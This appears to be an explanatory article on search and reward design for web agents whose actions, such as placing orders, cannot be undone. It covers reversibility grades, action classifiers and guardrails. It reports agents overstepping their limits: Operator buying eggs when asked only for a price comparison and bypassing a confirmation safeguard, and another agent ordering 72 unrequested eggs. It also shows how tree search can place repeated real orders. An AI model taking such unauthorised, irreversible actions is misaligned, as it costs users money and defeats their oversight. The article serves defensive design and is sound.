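# Search and reward design for web agents whose actions cannot be undone

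## Web agents, tree search and actions that cannot be undone

A web agent is a language model that carries out a user's instruction, such as "book a table for two on Friday" or "cancel my gym membership", by reading web pages and issuing browser actions. It uses the same sites a person would, one click or typed phrase at a time. The simplest agents take whichever action looks best on the current page, then do the same on the next. Since 2024, researchers have had some success with tree search, an older artificial intelligence technique in which the agent tries several courses of action, compares where they lead and keeps the best. On a live website, though, the agent often can't try an action without actually carrying it out, so testing what happens when it submits an order means placing a real order.

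### What a web agent sees and does

At each step, the surrounding software gives the model the user's instruction, a description of the current page and some record of earlier steps. The model outputs one action, the browser carries it out, and the loop repeats with the new page.

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical interface. The agent receives the page's address, the open tabs and the content of the active tab. The content can be a screenshot, raw HTML or an accessibility tree, which is a trimmed outline that lists each useful element's role (such as link or button), text and properties. Every element has a number, so the model can write "click [1582]" to press the "Add to Cart" button. The agent can also type into a field, hover, press a key combination, scroll, manage tabs, go to an address and move back or forward through the history. A stop action ends the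 run and returns the answer if the user asked for one.

A shop's server holds stock levels, past orders, saved addresses and payment cards, but any one page shows a web agent only a small part of this data. Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, therefore treat web browsing as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which each action changes the state of the world and the agent has to choose the next one with incomplete information about that state.

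*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) divides the state into temporary and persistent state. Temporary state exists only in the open page, such as the scroll position, an open menu or a half-filled form. Persistent state outlasts the page and includes server records, cookies and stored browser data. The agent sees a fair amount of the temporary state but very little of the persistent state, where the serious mistakes happen.

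### The cable task

A user might ask a web agent to order the cheapest USB-C cable rated four stars or more and send it to their home address. The first few pages the agent reaches might look like this.

- **A.** The shop's home page, with the user logged in.
  - Search for "USB-C cable" → **B.** Results in the shop's default order.
    - Sort by price → **C.** The top cable costs $2.99 and has 2.8 stars.
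    - Tick "four stars and up" → **D.** Only well-rated cables, still in the default order.
    - Click the first result → **E.** A sponsored cable with 4.6 stars, at $14.99.
  - Open the "Electronics" menu → **F.** Televisions and headphones, no cables in sight.

The right route goes through D and then sorts by price, which brings up a 4.3-star cable at $6.49. But all six pages omit two important facts. The shop adds a delivery charge at checkout, so the cheapest listing may not be the cheapest order, and the account's default address is an old office. The agent can learn either fact only by moving closer to the purchase.

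### Searching instead of guessing

The list above is a small search tree, which records the page states reached and the actions that lead from one to the next. A tree search builds this record by repeating a cycle. The model proposes several actions on the current page, and a judge, which is also a language model, rates the actions or the pages they lead to. The search program then chooses the most promising candidate anywhere in the tree, including on pages the agent has already left. If the candidate belongs to an earlier page, the program returns the browser to that page, which is called backtracking. Then the cycle starts again. The frontier is the set of proposed actions that the browser has not yet carried out.

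Best-first search always takes the highest-scoring entry on its waiting list. In the cable task, it might sort by price, arrive at C, give C a poor score because of the 2.8 stars, and return to B to try the rating filter. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of search on realistic websites in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*. Their search considered up to five actions per page and paths up to five actions deep. The agent committed to the best path found once the search had used its budget of 20 states, or earlier if a page scored above a set threshold. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, success rose from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena and from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, a companion benchmark whose tasks involve images. On 200 of the VisualWebArena tasks, success rose with the search budget, from 24.5% without search to 32.0% with a budget of five states and 37.0%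 with a budget of 20.

A cruder way to use the same computing power is to run the whole task several times and keep the run that the judge scores highest. Koh and colleagues tried that too, and the gains began to level off at about seven runs, with 30% success. In the cable task, seven complete runs would place seven orders.

Monte Carlo tree search, which relies on repeated sampling, was introduced by Rémi Coulom for computer Go and later became a core part of AlphaGo (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, 2025). In each round, the program moves down the tree from its root, favouring branches that have done well but giving some preference to those it has rarely tried. At the edge of the tree, it adds a new node, continues from there to estimate the outcome, and passes the result back up to every node along the path. Over many rounds,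 the estimates improve and the program spends more of its effort on the branches that keep doing well. This suits problems where nobody can write a good scoring rule in advance. Dihan and colleagues consider the method a bad fit for the web because it needs many of these trial continuations and a resource-intensive reset of the environment between them. *Plan-MCTS* (2026) applies it to subplans, which are short goals in plain language such as "filter the results by price", instead of single clicks.

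### The assumption carried over from games

Both kinds of search assume that the program can try a move and take it back. A Go program can do this because it tries the move on its own copy of the board, which it can discard without affecting the real game. A web agent has no copy of the shop's website, so its clicks go to the real server.

This hardly matters for most of the cable task, because searching, sorting, filtering and opening product pages have almost no lasting effect. Going back is possible but fiddly. The browser's back button can lose the scroll position and any typed text, so Koh and colleagues reset the environment and replay the actions that led to the page they want.

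Then the agent puts the $6.49 cable in the cart and reaches the checkout page. The model proposes three actions: change the delivery address, return to the results, or place the order. Suppose the search places the order, the confirmation page shows the old office address, and the judge gives that page a low score. The program backtracks and the browser displays the results page again, but the order is still on the server and the shop has charged the card. If the program later replays the path to any page beyond the purchase, it places a second order. The rest of the tree is also out of date. The cart is now empty, so a checkout page recorded earlier may no longer exist in that form.

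A good judge does not fully protect against this, because scoring happens after the actions are carried out. In Koh and colleagues' algorithm, the program carries out each candidate action on a page, adds the resulting states to the queue, and scores each state only when its turn comes. If "place order" is among the five candidates, the order goes through before the judge scores the result.

Koh and colleagues acknowledge the problem, giving the example of placing an order, which is hard to undo. They write that any real deployment would have to restrict the search to actions that do no lasting damage, using either a classifier that predicts which actions are destructive or hand-written rules for particular sites. Dihan and colleagues built a search that sorts actions by their effect on persistent state and holds back the risky ones. But a blanket ban on irreversible actions (those whose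 effect on persistent state the agent cannot cancel) would make the cable task impossible, since the user asked for an order. The agent eventually has to place one, preferably after it has learned everything it can from actions it can undo.

### Reward, and its two uses

A reward is a number that says how good an action, a page or a whole run is. The term covers both the judge's scores in a tree search and the scores developers use to train a model by reinforcement learning, which causes some confusion. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, distinguish the two uses by their effect on the model. A search reward guides one attempt at one task and is then discarded, leaving the model unchanged, while a training reward changes the model's parameters and so makes the rewarded behaviour more likely in every later task.

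Suppose the judge gives page D a score of 0.9 even though the cables haven't been sorted by price. During a search, one user may overpay by a few dollars for a cable as a result. If the same error is repeated over many runs during training, the model learns to skip sorting, even in errands that have nothing to do with cables.

An outcome reward scores whether the whole task succeeded, while a process reward model scores individual steps. Outcome rewards are usually easier to define, but on a live shopping site they arrive after the purchase, too late to help a search decide whether to buy.

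### WebArena, and what a reset hides

Much of the evidence about web agents comes from sites that researchers can reset. Zhou and colleagues built WebArena as a set of working websites that anyone can host on their own machine. It includes a shop with about 90,000 products, a discussion forum modelled on Reddit, a copy of the code-hosting service GitLab, and an administration system for an online store, along with a map, an offline Wikipedia and a few tools. They avoided live sites because anti-bot checks and changing content would make it hard to compare agents fairly.

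The team produced the benchmark's 812 tasks by filling in 241 templates. In one template, the agent must create an account on one site identical to the user's account on another, with the site names left blank. Each template yields 3.3 tasks on average, so the tasks are less varied than 812 separately written ones would be. Some tasks require the agent to find a piece of information, some to find a particular page, and some to change something, such as a setting, a post or an order.

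A program computes the outcome reward. For an information task, it compares the agent's answer with a reference answer, sometimes using a language model when the wording can vary. For other tasks, it inspects the page or queries the site's database to check, for example, that an order exists. The best GPT-4 agent in the original paper completed 14.41% of the tasks, compared with 78.24% for computer science students who tried a sample of them.

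Each WebArena site runs in a Docker container, a sealed package that holds the software and all its data. After an agent changes something, the researcher deletes the container and starts a new one from the original image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. This makes the experiments repeatable and erases the agent's mistakes, so a wrong order leads at most to a failed task.

The success rate therefore does not distinguish harmless failures from harmful ones. An agent that gives up at the search box scores zero, and so does an agent that ships three wrong cables to the old office. An agent can also do damage and still score 1. For a task that asks the agent to post a question in a New York forum, Zhou and colleagues print a check that looks up only the latest post and tests whether it is in the right place and contains the right words. Two botched posts before it would not change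 the score. So a WebArena success rate is decent evidence that an agent can find its way around websites, but very weak evidence of how much harm it would do on live ones. Ranking search methods by success rate alone could even favour reckless ones, because the score does not deduct for damage done along the way.

A real case closely resembles the cable task. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, asked Operator, OpenAI's web agent, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered", and gave it his address and his logins for grocery services. He wanted a price comparison, but Operator bought the eggs. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, the purchase came to $31.43 and bypassed a safeguard that was supposed to require the user's confirmation. OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and that it was tightening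 its confirmation requirements. Under WebArena's rules Fowler's request would count as an information task, and the program would check only the answer, so Operator would have passed if it had reported the right price after buying the eggs.

When an agent makes a wrong purchase on a live site, someone also has to pay for it. Aaron Painter, chief executive of Nametag, argues in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* that banks hold users responsible for an agent's purchases once they have authorised the agent. Kiplinger lists American Express as the only card provider that offers protection against incorrect purchases by AI.

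Agents have become much more capable since the first WebArena results. Dihan and colleagues reached 54.6% on the benchmark in December 2025 with GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, so agents built on the models of late 2026 can probably do better. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) describes users who happily leave restaurant bookings and email inboxes to agents. But agents still buy things nobody asked for. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reports an investor's account of an agent that added 72 eggs to a grocery order although his list had no eggs.

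## Deciding which actions can be undone

Before each click on a live shopping site, a search program has to determine whether the agent could undo it. Dihan and colleagues' search system, WebOperator, sorts every proposed action into one of four classes. Safe actions, such as scrolling or opening a menu, change only temporary state, and moving to another page also counts as safe. Destructive actions change persistent state. Terminating actions end the search and return the result. Invalid actions, such as clicking a disabled button, would only raise an error, so the program rejects them and has the model propose another action.

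The destructive class is much wider than the set of irreversible actions. Putting a cable in the cart and sending the seller a message both count as destructive because they change the shop's records. The agent can take the cable out of the cart, but it can't unsend the message. The wide class suits WebOperator's search tree because either action can make earlier pages out of date, and the program starts a new tree afterwards. It is less useful for protecting the user. In the cable task, a search that avoids the cart button as strictly as the order button will be slow to reach the checkout page and find the delivery charge.

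### Three grades of reversibility

Three grades separate these cases better: temporary, persistent but cancellable, and irreversible. A persistent but cancellable action outlasts the page, but the agent can reverse it without anyone's help. Ten actions from the cable task sort like this:

| Action | Grade | How the agent would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Scroll down the results | Temporary | Scroll back up |
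| Tick "four stars and up" | Temporary | Untick it |
| Open a cable's product page | Temporary | Return to the results |
| Type the home address into a form without saving | Temporary | Clear the field |
| Add the $6.49 cable to the cart | Persistent but cancellable | Remove it |
| Make the home address the default | Persistent but cancellable | Choose the office address again |
| Delete the office address | Cancellable if the agent copied it first | Type it in again |
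| Log out | Cancellable if the agent can log in by itself | Log in again |
| Send the seller a question | Irreversible | No way to unsend it |
| Place the order | Irreversible | No reliable way |

Opening a product page may add the cable to a "recently viewed" list on the server, so strictly speaking the action isn't temporary. That record hardly matters in a shop, but it would on a professional network that shows members who has looked at their profile.

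The last few rows are harder to grade. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring something exactly: a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can already write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting the office address leaves no record unless the agent copies the address first. After logging out, the agent can't log back in if the user logged in by hand and kept the password private. The seller may already have read the message. Many shops let buyers cancel an order for a short time, but the agent can't be sure that the cancellation will work before the warehouse packs the parcel. A designer should therefore grade the order as irreversible, even though a cancellation may sometimes succeed.

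Researchers disagree about whether a sent message can be undone. *Task-State Governance* (2026) has a middle grade, "compensatable", which includes a mistaken notification that the agent can follow with a cancellation message. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) counts a sent email as irreversible because the agent's software cannot restore the earlier state on its own. The stricter definition is safer for a search, because the looser one could let a program send the seller five versions of a message and then apologize for four of them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also counts an action as irreversible if compensating for it would cost too much, which may well be true of buying a $6.49 cable that costs $8 to return.

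People can easily grade the same action differently, even with written definitions. Waghmare and Sufi drafted grades on a five-level scale for 536 software tools that agents can call. Sufi then reviewed a sample with AI assistance. His ratings matched the draft for only 75 of 148 tools and were stricter for 67 of the other 73. He approved most of the AI's suggestions in batches, so this is weak evidence about which grades were right. But some of the disagreements came from assumptions that a designer can write next to each grade, such as who could carry out the recovery and whether an outsider would notice the change.

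In their file experiments, Waghmare and Sufi also found that undoing an action by restoring a saved copy erases whatever someone else has added since the copy was made. If the user's partner has put batteries in a shared cart, an agent that undoes its changes by emptying the cart removes the batteries too.

### The check before the action

WebOperator can't rely on a list of graded actions for every website, so it applies a quick rule to each proposed action:

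- If the user isn't logged in, the action passes as harmless.
- Scrolling, switching tabs and most other actions besides clicks also pass.
- A click passes unless its target is a button.
- A button passes if its label suggests navigation or something short-lived, such as "back", "search", "refresh" or "export". It also passes if it is disabled or opens a pop-up.
- The rule flags every other button as potentially destructive. It also flags pressing Enter in a text field, since that often submits a form.

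The rule handles the main steps of the cable task well. It flags "Add to cart" and "Place order" but not the sort menu or the product links. It is less consistent about searching. It flags the action when the agent types "USB-C cable" and presses Enter, but not when the agent submits the same query by clicking the "Search" button beside the box.

The rule can also miss real changes. On many shopping sites, a menu in the cart changes the quantity as soon as someone picks a number. Choosing "3" from that menu isn't a click on a button, so the rule passes it, and the agent may later order three cables.

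### The check after the action

Every request a browser sends to a website has a method. GET retrieves data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE usually create, change or remove something. After each action, WebOperator inspects the resulting requests. It treats GET requests as harmless and the other four as signs of a change to persistent state.

On WebArena, this second check confirmed only about 37% of the actions that the first check had flagged, so the rest were apparently harmless. But this figure measures how often the two rules agree, and neither rule tests what changed on the server. Some of the confirmed actions were probably cancellable too, so the share of flagged actions that were irreversible may be well below 37%.

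Dihan and colleagues don't report how often the opposite error occurs, where the first check misses an irreversible action. Such misses can place unwanted orders. The low confirmation rate doesn't rule them out, because a rule can flag many harmless buttons and still miss a dangerous link. WebOperator's success rate doesn't rule them out either, because WebArena doesn't deduct points for damage. A researcher could measure the misses by comparing the site's database before and after every action, including unflagged ones, and grading each change.

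### Where the two checks fail

Both checks rely on conventions that websites are free to ignore. A few plausible cases show what can go wrong:

| Action | Check before | Check after | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click "Search" on a site that sends queries by POST | Harmless | Persistent change | Nothing lasting |
| Click a "Log out" link that uses GET | Harmless | Harmless | The session ends |
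| Click an "Unsubscribe" link that uses GET | Harmless | Harmless | The user leaves a mailing list |
| Click "Place order" as a guest | Harmless | Persistent change | The shop takes the order |

The POST search wastes some effort because the program discards a usable search tree. The log-out link is worse, because both of Dihan and colleagues' checks would miss it, even though they list logging out as a destructive action. If the program then detects that the user is logged out, the first check allows every later action, including clicking the order button in a guest checkout.

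The guest order shows why a check after the action can't prevent harm. By the time the program detects the POST request, the shop has the order, so the program can correct its search tree but can't undo the order. Dihan and colleagues accept that their checks may fail on unusual pages, and they describe WebOperator's careful method of returning to earlier pages as a backup. This method keeps the search consistent but can't undo an order either.

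Agents left to themselves can also warn the user too late. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on cancellations where a second item also matched the request. In one version of the test, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other match in 63% of the runs in which it acted, but only after the cancellation had gone through.

A designer could run the second check earlier. Browser automation tools can hold a request before it leaves the browser, so the program could grade a POST request at that point. That would catch the guest order but not the log-out link.

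### Learned classifiers and warnings

A model trained on thousands of labelled actions might handle unusual pages better than a fixed rule. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) provides 4,939 actions from 193 real websites, each labelled SAFE, LOW or HIGH by trained annotators. SAFE actions have trivial effects, like typing a review without submitting it. LOW actions have minor, reversible effects on the user alone, like adding an item to a cart or logging out. HIGH actions have significant or irreversible effects, like sending an email or deleting an account.

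These labels come close to the three grades, but they mix how serious an action is with whether anyone can undo it. For example, booking a test drive is HIGH even if the agent could cancel it a minute later. A model's recall on HIGH actions (the share of them it labels HIGH) is therefore only a rough guide to how many irreversible actions it would catch.

Without special training, the models did badly. GPT-4o's recall on HIGH actions ranged from 24.0% to 54.5%, depending on the test set and on whether the model received a screenshot or text. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 ranged from 26.0% to 50.8%. Zheng and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on part of their data, which raised its recall from 14.0–22.3% to 66.8–90.2%.

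Those results ranged from 90.2%, on new websites in subject areas that the model had seen in training, down to 66.8%, on social and entertainment sites, which were absent from the training data. A classifier trained partly on shopping sites may do fairly well on an unfamiliar shop, but it is too unreliable to be trusted to stop an agent from posting on an unfamiliar social network. The models in this comparison are old, and newer ones probably do better without training.

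The trained models also raised false alarms, often because a button's label suggested a more final action than the button performed. One model labelled a "Checkout" button HIGH, although clicking it didn't submit an order. In the cable task, that mistake would keep the agent from reaching the page with the delivery charge.

*Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) describes an older system, InferAct, which warns about particular purchases instead of purchases in general. The researcher lists the critical actions in advance, such as clicking "Buy Now". When the agent tries one, a language model uses the agent's steps to infer what task it seems to be doing, and compares that task with the user's instruction. In one example, InferAct raised an alert when an agent had chosen custom-sized blackout shades for a user who wanted them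 66 by 66 inches.

A good version of this would allow the purchase of the right cable and block the purchase of the wrong one, which a grade alone can't do. But someone has to list every critical action, which is easy for one simulated shop and infeasible for the whole web. Fang and colleagues don't report recall in their main results. On the shopping task, InferAct's best macro-F1, a combined measure of how well it recognises both good and bad runs, was 0.619 out of 1.

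A warning system must also be given the relevant facts. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on harmful confirmations and separately asked the same models whether to stop. They answered "stop" in 29–45% of harmful tasks when the decisive fact was on the site record they were viewing, but in 2–14% when it had appeared several screens earlier in an email. A check on the cable order should therefore receive the user's instruction together with the checkout page, so that it includes both "home address" and the old office address.

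Other work from 2026 gives mixed results, mostly outside the web. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested guardrails on desktop tasks. The guardrails are models that approve or block an action before the agent takes it. The best one classified 79.9% of 324 actions correctly. They then added it to an agent working through 45 tasks with hidden hazards. Unsafe completions fell only from 17 (37.8%) to 15 (33.3%), a drop small enough to be chance, and the number of safe completions didn't change.

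*DreamGuard* (2026), a guardrail for agents that call software tools, scored 96.3% on one benchmark's measure of intervening before the first hazardous action. In a separate test with a GPT-5.1 agent, its safety rate was 72.92%. *SafePred* (2026) uses a model to predict an action's consequences before the agent takes it, and *SeerGuard* (2026) does the same for phone apps. Prediction might help with the "Checkout" problem, but in SafePred's tests, open models without extra training often wrongly rated reasonable exploration as high risk. None of these results measures recall for irreversible actions on live websites, so WebGuard's numbers remain the closest available.

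### Setting the threshold

A false alarm usually causes a short delay while the search holds the action back and tries something else, or the program asks the user. A missed irreversible action has permanent effects and closes off other options. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) makes this point about long tasks, where an irreversible early mistake limits every later attempt to correct it.

The two costs determine how cautious the program should be. Let *p* be the probability that an action is irreversible and wrong, *M* the cost of missing such an action, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. The program should hold the action back when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). For example, if an unwanted order costs the user $20 in postage and inconvenience, and a false alarm wastes 10 cents' worth of time, the program should hold back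 any action with more than about a 0.5% chance of being an irreversible mistake.

A classifier like WebGuard's estimates only how risky an action is, not whether it is wrong. If one in ten of the irreversible actions a search tries would be a mistake, the average miss costs $2, and the program should hold back any action with more than about a 5% chance of being irreversible. Fang and colleagues' cost measure weights misses and false alarms equally, which would set the threshold at 50%. They chose equal weights for simplicity, because pricing real consequences takes expert knowledge of each task, but this makes the measure unsuitable for a live shop.

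By this reasoning, WebOperator's 37% confirmation rate is tolerable, because it means fewer than two false alarms for each confirmed change. The unmeasured misses are a much bigger concern.

Tree search makes those misses more likely because it tries more actions than a simple agent does. Suppose a search considers five irreversible actions and the classifier has a 90.2% chance of catching each one, which is WebGuard's best result for the trained 7B model. If its errors are independent, the classifier has about a 40% chance of missing at least one. Even with 95% recall, which Zheng and colleagues call intolerable for financial or legal actions, the chance is about 23%.

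WebGuard lets users choose whether the agent pauses at LOW actions or only at HIGH ones. Pausing at LOW also stops HIGH actions that the classifier has mislabelled as LOW, so only those mislabelled as SAFE get through. However, the agent then pauses at every "Add to cart". These pauses would be very annoying if the agent asked the user a question each time, but they matter less if the search tries other actions first.

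Considering what an agent did earlier can catch far more attacks per additional approval than applying stricter rules to single actions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed logs of agents using software tools, including 29 runs in which they could trace a successful attack to a particular action. Stopping only severe actions caught 9 of the 29 attacks and required 1,087 approvals across 1,209 ordinary runs. Stopping every action that wrote data caught 18 and required 1,895 approvals. A third policy also treated web visits as possible leaks once the agent had read any data, and it caught all 29 with only nine more approvals. All 11 extra catches depended on that assumption about web visits, so the result is weak evidence that the policy would catch other attacks.

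The default for unfamiliar actions also matters. Waghmare and Sufi give an unrecognised tool the most severe grade, and lower a tool's grade only when the action fits a narrow description of something harmless. WebOperator's first check instead passes links and menus unless a rule flags them. For a live shop, the stricter default is better. The search can freely scroll, sort, filter and open product pages, and hold back any control it doesn't recognise. It will sometimes hold back a harmless button, but it will also hold back an unfamiliar link that deletes an address or places an order.

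## Searching over plans instead of single clicks

After deciding which actions a search may try freely, a designer has to decide whether each branch of the search tree should be a single click or a subplan of several clicks. Subplans make the tree much smaller, and the best evidence suggests that they also raise success rates. But they make it easier to overlook a step that places an order, because a harmless-sounding subplan like "finish the checkout" can contain one.

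### Search over single clicks

Koh and colleagues describe their 2024 method as the first tree search to improve language-model agents on realistic web tasks. Each branch is one browser action. On each page, the program samples 20 possible next actions from the model, carries out the five most common and adds the resulting states to its queue.

A new state enters the queue with the score of the page it came from, because scoring it immediately would require more moving back and forth between pages. In the cable task, the four-star filter and the link to the sponsored cable would therefore start with the same score. The program can compare them only after it returns to each page and scores it.

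The judge, GPT-4o, receives the user's instruction, recent screenshots, the earlier actions and the page's address. It then classifies the agent as having succeeded (1), failed (0), or not yet succeeded but being on the right track (0.5). The program collects 20 of these verdicts and averages their scores. If 16 verdicts for page D are "on the right track" and four are "failed", D scores 0.4.

On a subset of 200 VisualWebArena tasks, success rose from 28.5% with one answer from the judge per page to 32.5% with five and 37.0% with 20. When Koh and colleagues replaced the judge with the benchmark's own success check, success reached 43.5%. That check gives no credit for partial progress, so 43.5% isn't a strict upper limit, but it suggests that this search would still fail many tasks with a more accurate judge.

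The scoring scale has a drawback for purchases. The task is incomplete until the order goes through, so an accurate judge can give any earlier page at most 0.5, even a checkout page with the right cable and the right address. A confirmation page with the old office address gets 0.55 if the judge overlooks the address in 11 of its 20 answers and marks the page a success. The search then ranks the wrong order above the correct checkout page.

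Koh and colleagues suggest restricting destructive actions through the judge's scores. But their judge scores a page only after the agent has acted, so the program would have to filter the candidate actions beforehand.

More than half of the gain came from looking one action ahead, which raised success on the same 200 tasks from 24.5% to 32.0%. Across the whole benchmark, search helped most on medium-difficulty tasks, which take a person four to nine actions. Success on these rose from 12.7% to 22.2%. On tasks of ten or more actions, success rose only from 10.2% to 14.9%, and Koh and colleagues suspect that these tasks need a deeper search tree.

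The work of searching a click-level tree grows quickly with depth. With five actions per page, a tree five actions deep already has 3,125 paths, and the cable task takes about eight actions: search, filter, sort, open the product, add it to the cart, go to the checkout, correct the address and order.

### How Plan-MCTS works

*Plan-MCTS*, from February 2026, describes a search system in which each branch is a subplan. With three subplans per page and a depth of five, the tree has at most 243 paths, and each path can cover many clicks. Besides the judge, the system has three components, each with its own prompt.

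The planner receives the user's instruction, the current page and a list of earlier subplans, each marked as completed or not. It is prompted to propose three candidates for the next step, all with the same immediate objective: the standard way to reach it, a version broken into smaller checks, and one that uses a different control or route. On page B, the candidates might be to tick the star filter, to tick it and confirm that the low-rated cables are gone, or to set the rating in the shop's advanced search form.

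The operator turns the chosen subplan into browser actions. It receives the list of earlier subplans but only the clicks from the current subplan. The reflector rewrites a subplan that has failed.

Each round of the search has five phases:

1. In selection, the program starts at the root of the tree and follows the subplan with the best selection score at each level, until it reaches one that it hasn't carried out yet.
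2. In execution, the operator carries out that subplan in the browser. The judge then checks whether the subplan did what it was meant to do and estimates progress towards the user's goal, which together give a reward between 0 and 1.
3. If the check fails, the reflector repairs the subplan.
4. In expansion, the planner proposes new subplans for the page that the agent has reached.
5. In backpropagation, the program updates the statistics of every subplan on the path back to the root.

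The reflector suggests a different approach if the subplan was impossible, and keeps only the first part if the subplan was sound but too long. The revised subplan must take between two and five actions and include any necessary preparation, such as closing a pop-up that covers the star filter.

This works well for a stuck filter but could be dangerous at checkout. If the order goes through but the confirmation page loads slowly, the judge may mark the subplan as failed, and the reflector may then propose another way to order the same cable.

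### The selection formula

For each subplan *p* available on page *s*, the program computes a selection score:

Q(s, p) + c · √(ln N(s) / N(s, p))

Q(s, p) is the average reward from the subplan so far. N(s) is the number of visits to the page, and N(s, p) is the number of those visits in which the program chose this subplan. The second part of the formula is an exploration bonus, which is large for subplans the program has rarely tried. The constant *c* sets the weight of the bonus.

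After a round that earns reward R, the program updates each subplan on the path:

N(s, p) ← N(s, p) + 1

Q(s, p) ← Q(s, p) + (R − Q(s, p)) / N(s, p)

This update keeps Q equal to the mean of all rewards so far without storing them. If a subplan has averaged 0.6 over six visits and then receives a reward of 0.95, its new average is 0.6 + (0.95 − 0.6)/7 = 0.65.

Now suppose the agent is at the checkout with the $6.49 cable, *c* is 1, and the program has visited this page ten times:

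| Subplan | Q | Visits | Bonus | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the delivery details | 0.6 | 6 | 0.62 | 1.22 |
| Compare the total with the next-cheapest cable | 0.5 | 3 | 0.88 | 1.38 |
| Place the order | 0.2 | 1 | 1.52 | 1.72 |

"Place the order" has the lowest average reward, perhaps because the judge penalized the office address on the confirmation page. The program still chooses it because it has tried that action the fewest times. If the program reaches the pages after the purchase by repeating the clicks that led there, every visit to this branch places a real order.

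The problem continues in later rounds. If the second order also earns 0.2, the score for ordering drops to 1.29, and the program chooses the price comparison, which scores 1.39. If the comparison earns 0.5 again, ordering scores 1.31 and the comparison 1.29, so the program places a third order.

A smaller *c* would prevent the repeat orders. With *c* at 0.2, checking the delivery details scores highest, at 0.72, and placing the order scores lowest, at 0.50. But a smaller *c* wouldn't prevent the first order, because the bonus grows without limit as the number of visits approaches zero. Programs of this kind usually try every candidate at least once, including the order, which can't be undone.

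The running mean also hides the damage. If one order earns 0.9 and another earns 0.1, the subplan's average is 0.5, but the user has two parcels on the way, one of them to the wrong address.

The example favors *Plan-MCTS* in one respect, because it gives the program two harmless alternatives to ordering. The actual planner prompt calls for three ways to reach the same objective, so when that objective is to buy the cable, all three candidates may end in an order.

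A designer could handle this by not letting the formula choose irreversible actions. The program should check each browser action as the operator proposes it, and stop the subplan before the first irreversible one. Judging the subplan by its wording isn't enough, because "review the order and continue" might or might not include the click that places the order.

### Execution in place of rollouts

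Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search uses random trial continuations, called rollouts. *Plan-MCTS* replaces them with the execution phase, partly because actions on the web can be irreversible. This helps somewhat, since an agent clicking at random in a logged-in shop could do almost anything. But the operator still carries out each chosen subplan on the site itself, and the system has no separate rule for orders, messages or deletions.

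*Plan-MCTS* also never explains how the browser gets back to earlier pages. Selection starts from the root in every round, so the browser often has to return to a page it left several subplans ago. This omission did little harm in the tests, which ran almost entirely on local copies of the WebArena sites, but anyone using the method on a live shop would have to design their own way of returning.

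### Subplans against clicks in the same environment

*Plan-MCTS* compared four searches on WebArena with the same browser setup and two models. Beam search, the simpler of the two algorithms used, keeps a fixed number of promising paths at each level.

| Search | Branches | Qwen3-VL-32B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | Clicks | 29.3% | 45.5% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Clicks | 29.3% | 45.8% |
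| Beam search | Subplans | 34.8% | 50.0% |
| Plan-MCTS | Subplans | 38.8% | 55.3% |

Plan-MCTS beat its click-level counterpart by 9.5 percentage points with both models. The Monte Carlo formula made almost no difference when the branches were clicks, so the larger branches seem to matter a great deal. Moving from beam search over subplans to Plan-MCTS added 4.0 and 5.3 points, but this gain is harder to interpret because it is unclear from the description whether the beam search also had the repair step.

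Plan-MCTS's advantage over click-level search varied by task type. On map tasks, GPT-5-mini did slightly better with click-level beam search (28.0%) than with Plan-MCTS (26.1%). On shopping tasks, Plan-MCTS scored 57.8%, compared with 46.5% for click-level Monte Carlo search.

Searching over subplans also took fewer browser actions than the matching click-level searches, with 40% fewer for beam search and 28% fewer for Plan-MCTS. On a live site, that means less waiting and fewer chances to do damage. But a scroll and an order each count as one action, so a search could take 28% fewer actions and still place just as many orders.

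The team also tested giving the models the full history of clicks instead of the short list of subplans. The operator's completion rate for subplans fell by about 10%, and the search used more tokens. This version still beat click-level search, so the shorter history accounts for only part of the gain.

A short history can also lose facts that matter later. For example, the entry "Open the checkout page: completed" doesn't include the fact that the default address is an old office. One of the judge prompts in *Plan-MCTS* includes a request for notes for future steps, but the planner's prompt has no field for them. A designer who wants the shorter history should probably add a field for facts such as the address and the delivery charge.

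The evidence for the repair step is weaker. Removing the step lowered success from 51.5% to 49.0% and lengthened the average path from 7.8 to 9.4 steps. The team doesn't state which model or tasks it used for this test, so it is hard to tell whether the 2.5-point drop is more than chance. A version that gave the models written feedback about the failure but left the failed subplan in place also did worse than the full system.

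### Comparisons with other agents

With GPT-4o, Plan-MCTS completed 39.2% of the tasks in WebArena. *Plan-MCTS* claims the best overall performance on the benchmark, but its own table lists AgentOccam at 45.7% with the older GPT-4 Turbo. AgentOccam doesn't search a tree and mostly relies on simplified pages and a short list of actions, both of which Plan-MCTS borrows. Koh and colleagues attribute the 45.7% to a version of AgentOccam with an added judge and list the plain version at 43.1%, which is still higher than Plan-MCTS's score.

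The table also leaves out WebOperator's 54.6% with the same model, although the related-work section cites it. Even when Dihan and colleagues halved WebOperator's budget from 20 steps to ten, it completed 42.7% of tasks. Plan-MCTS also had a nominal budget of ten, but that budget probably counts subplans, each of which can take several clicks.

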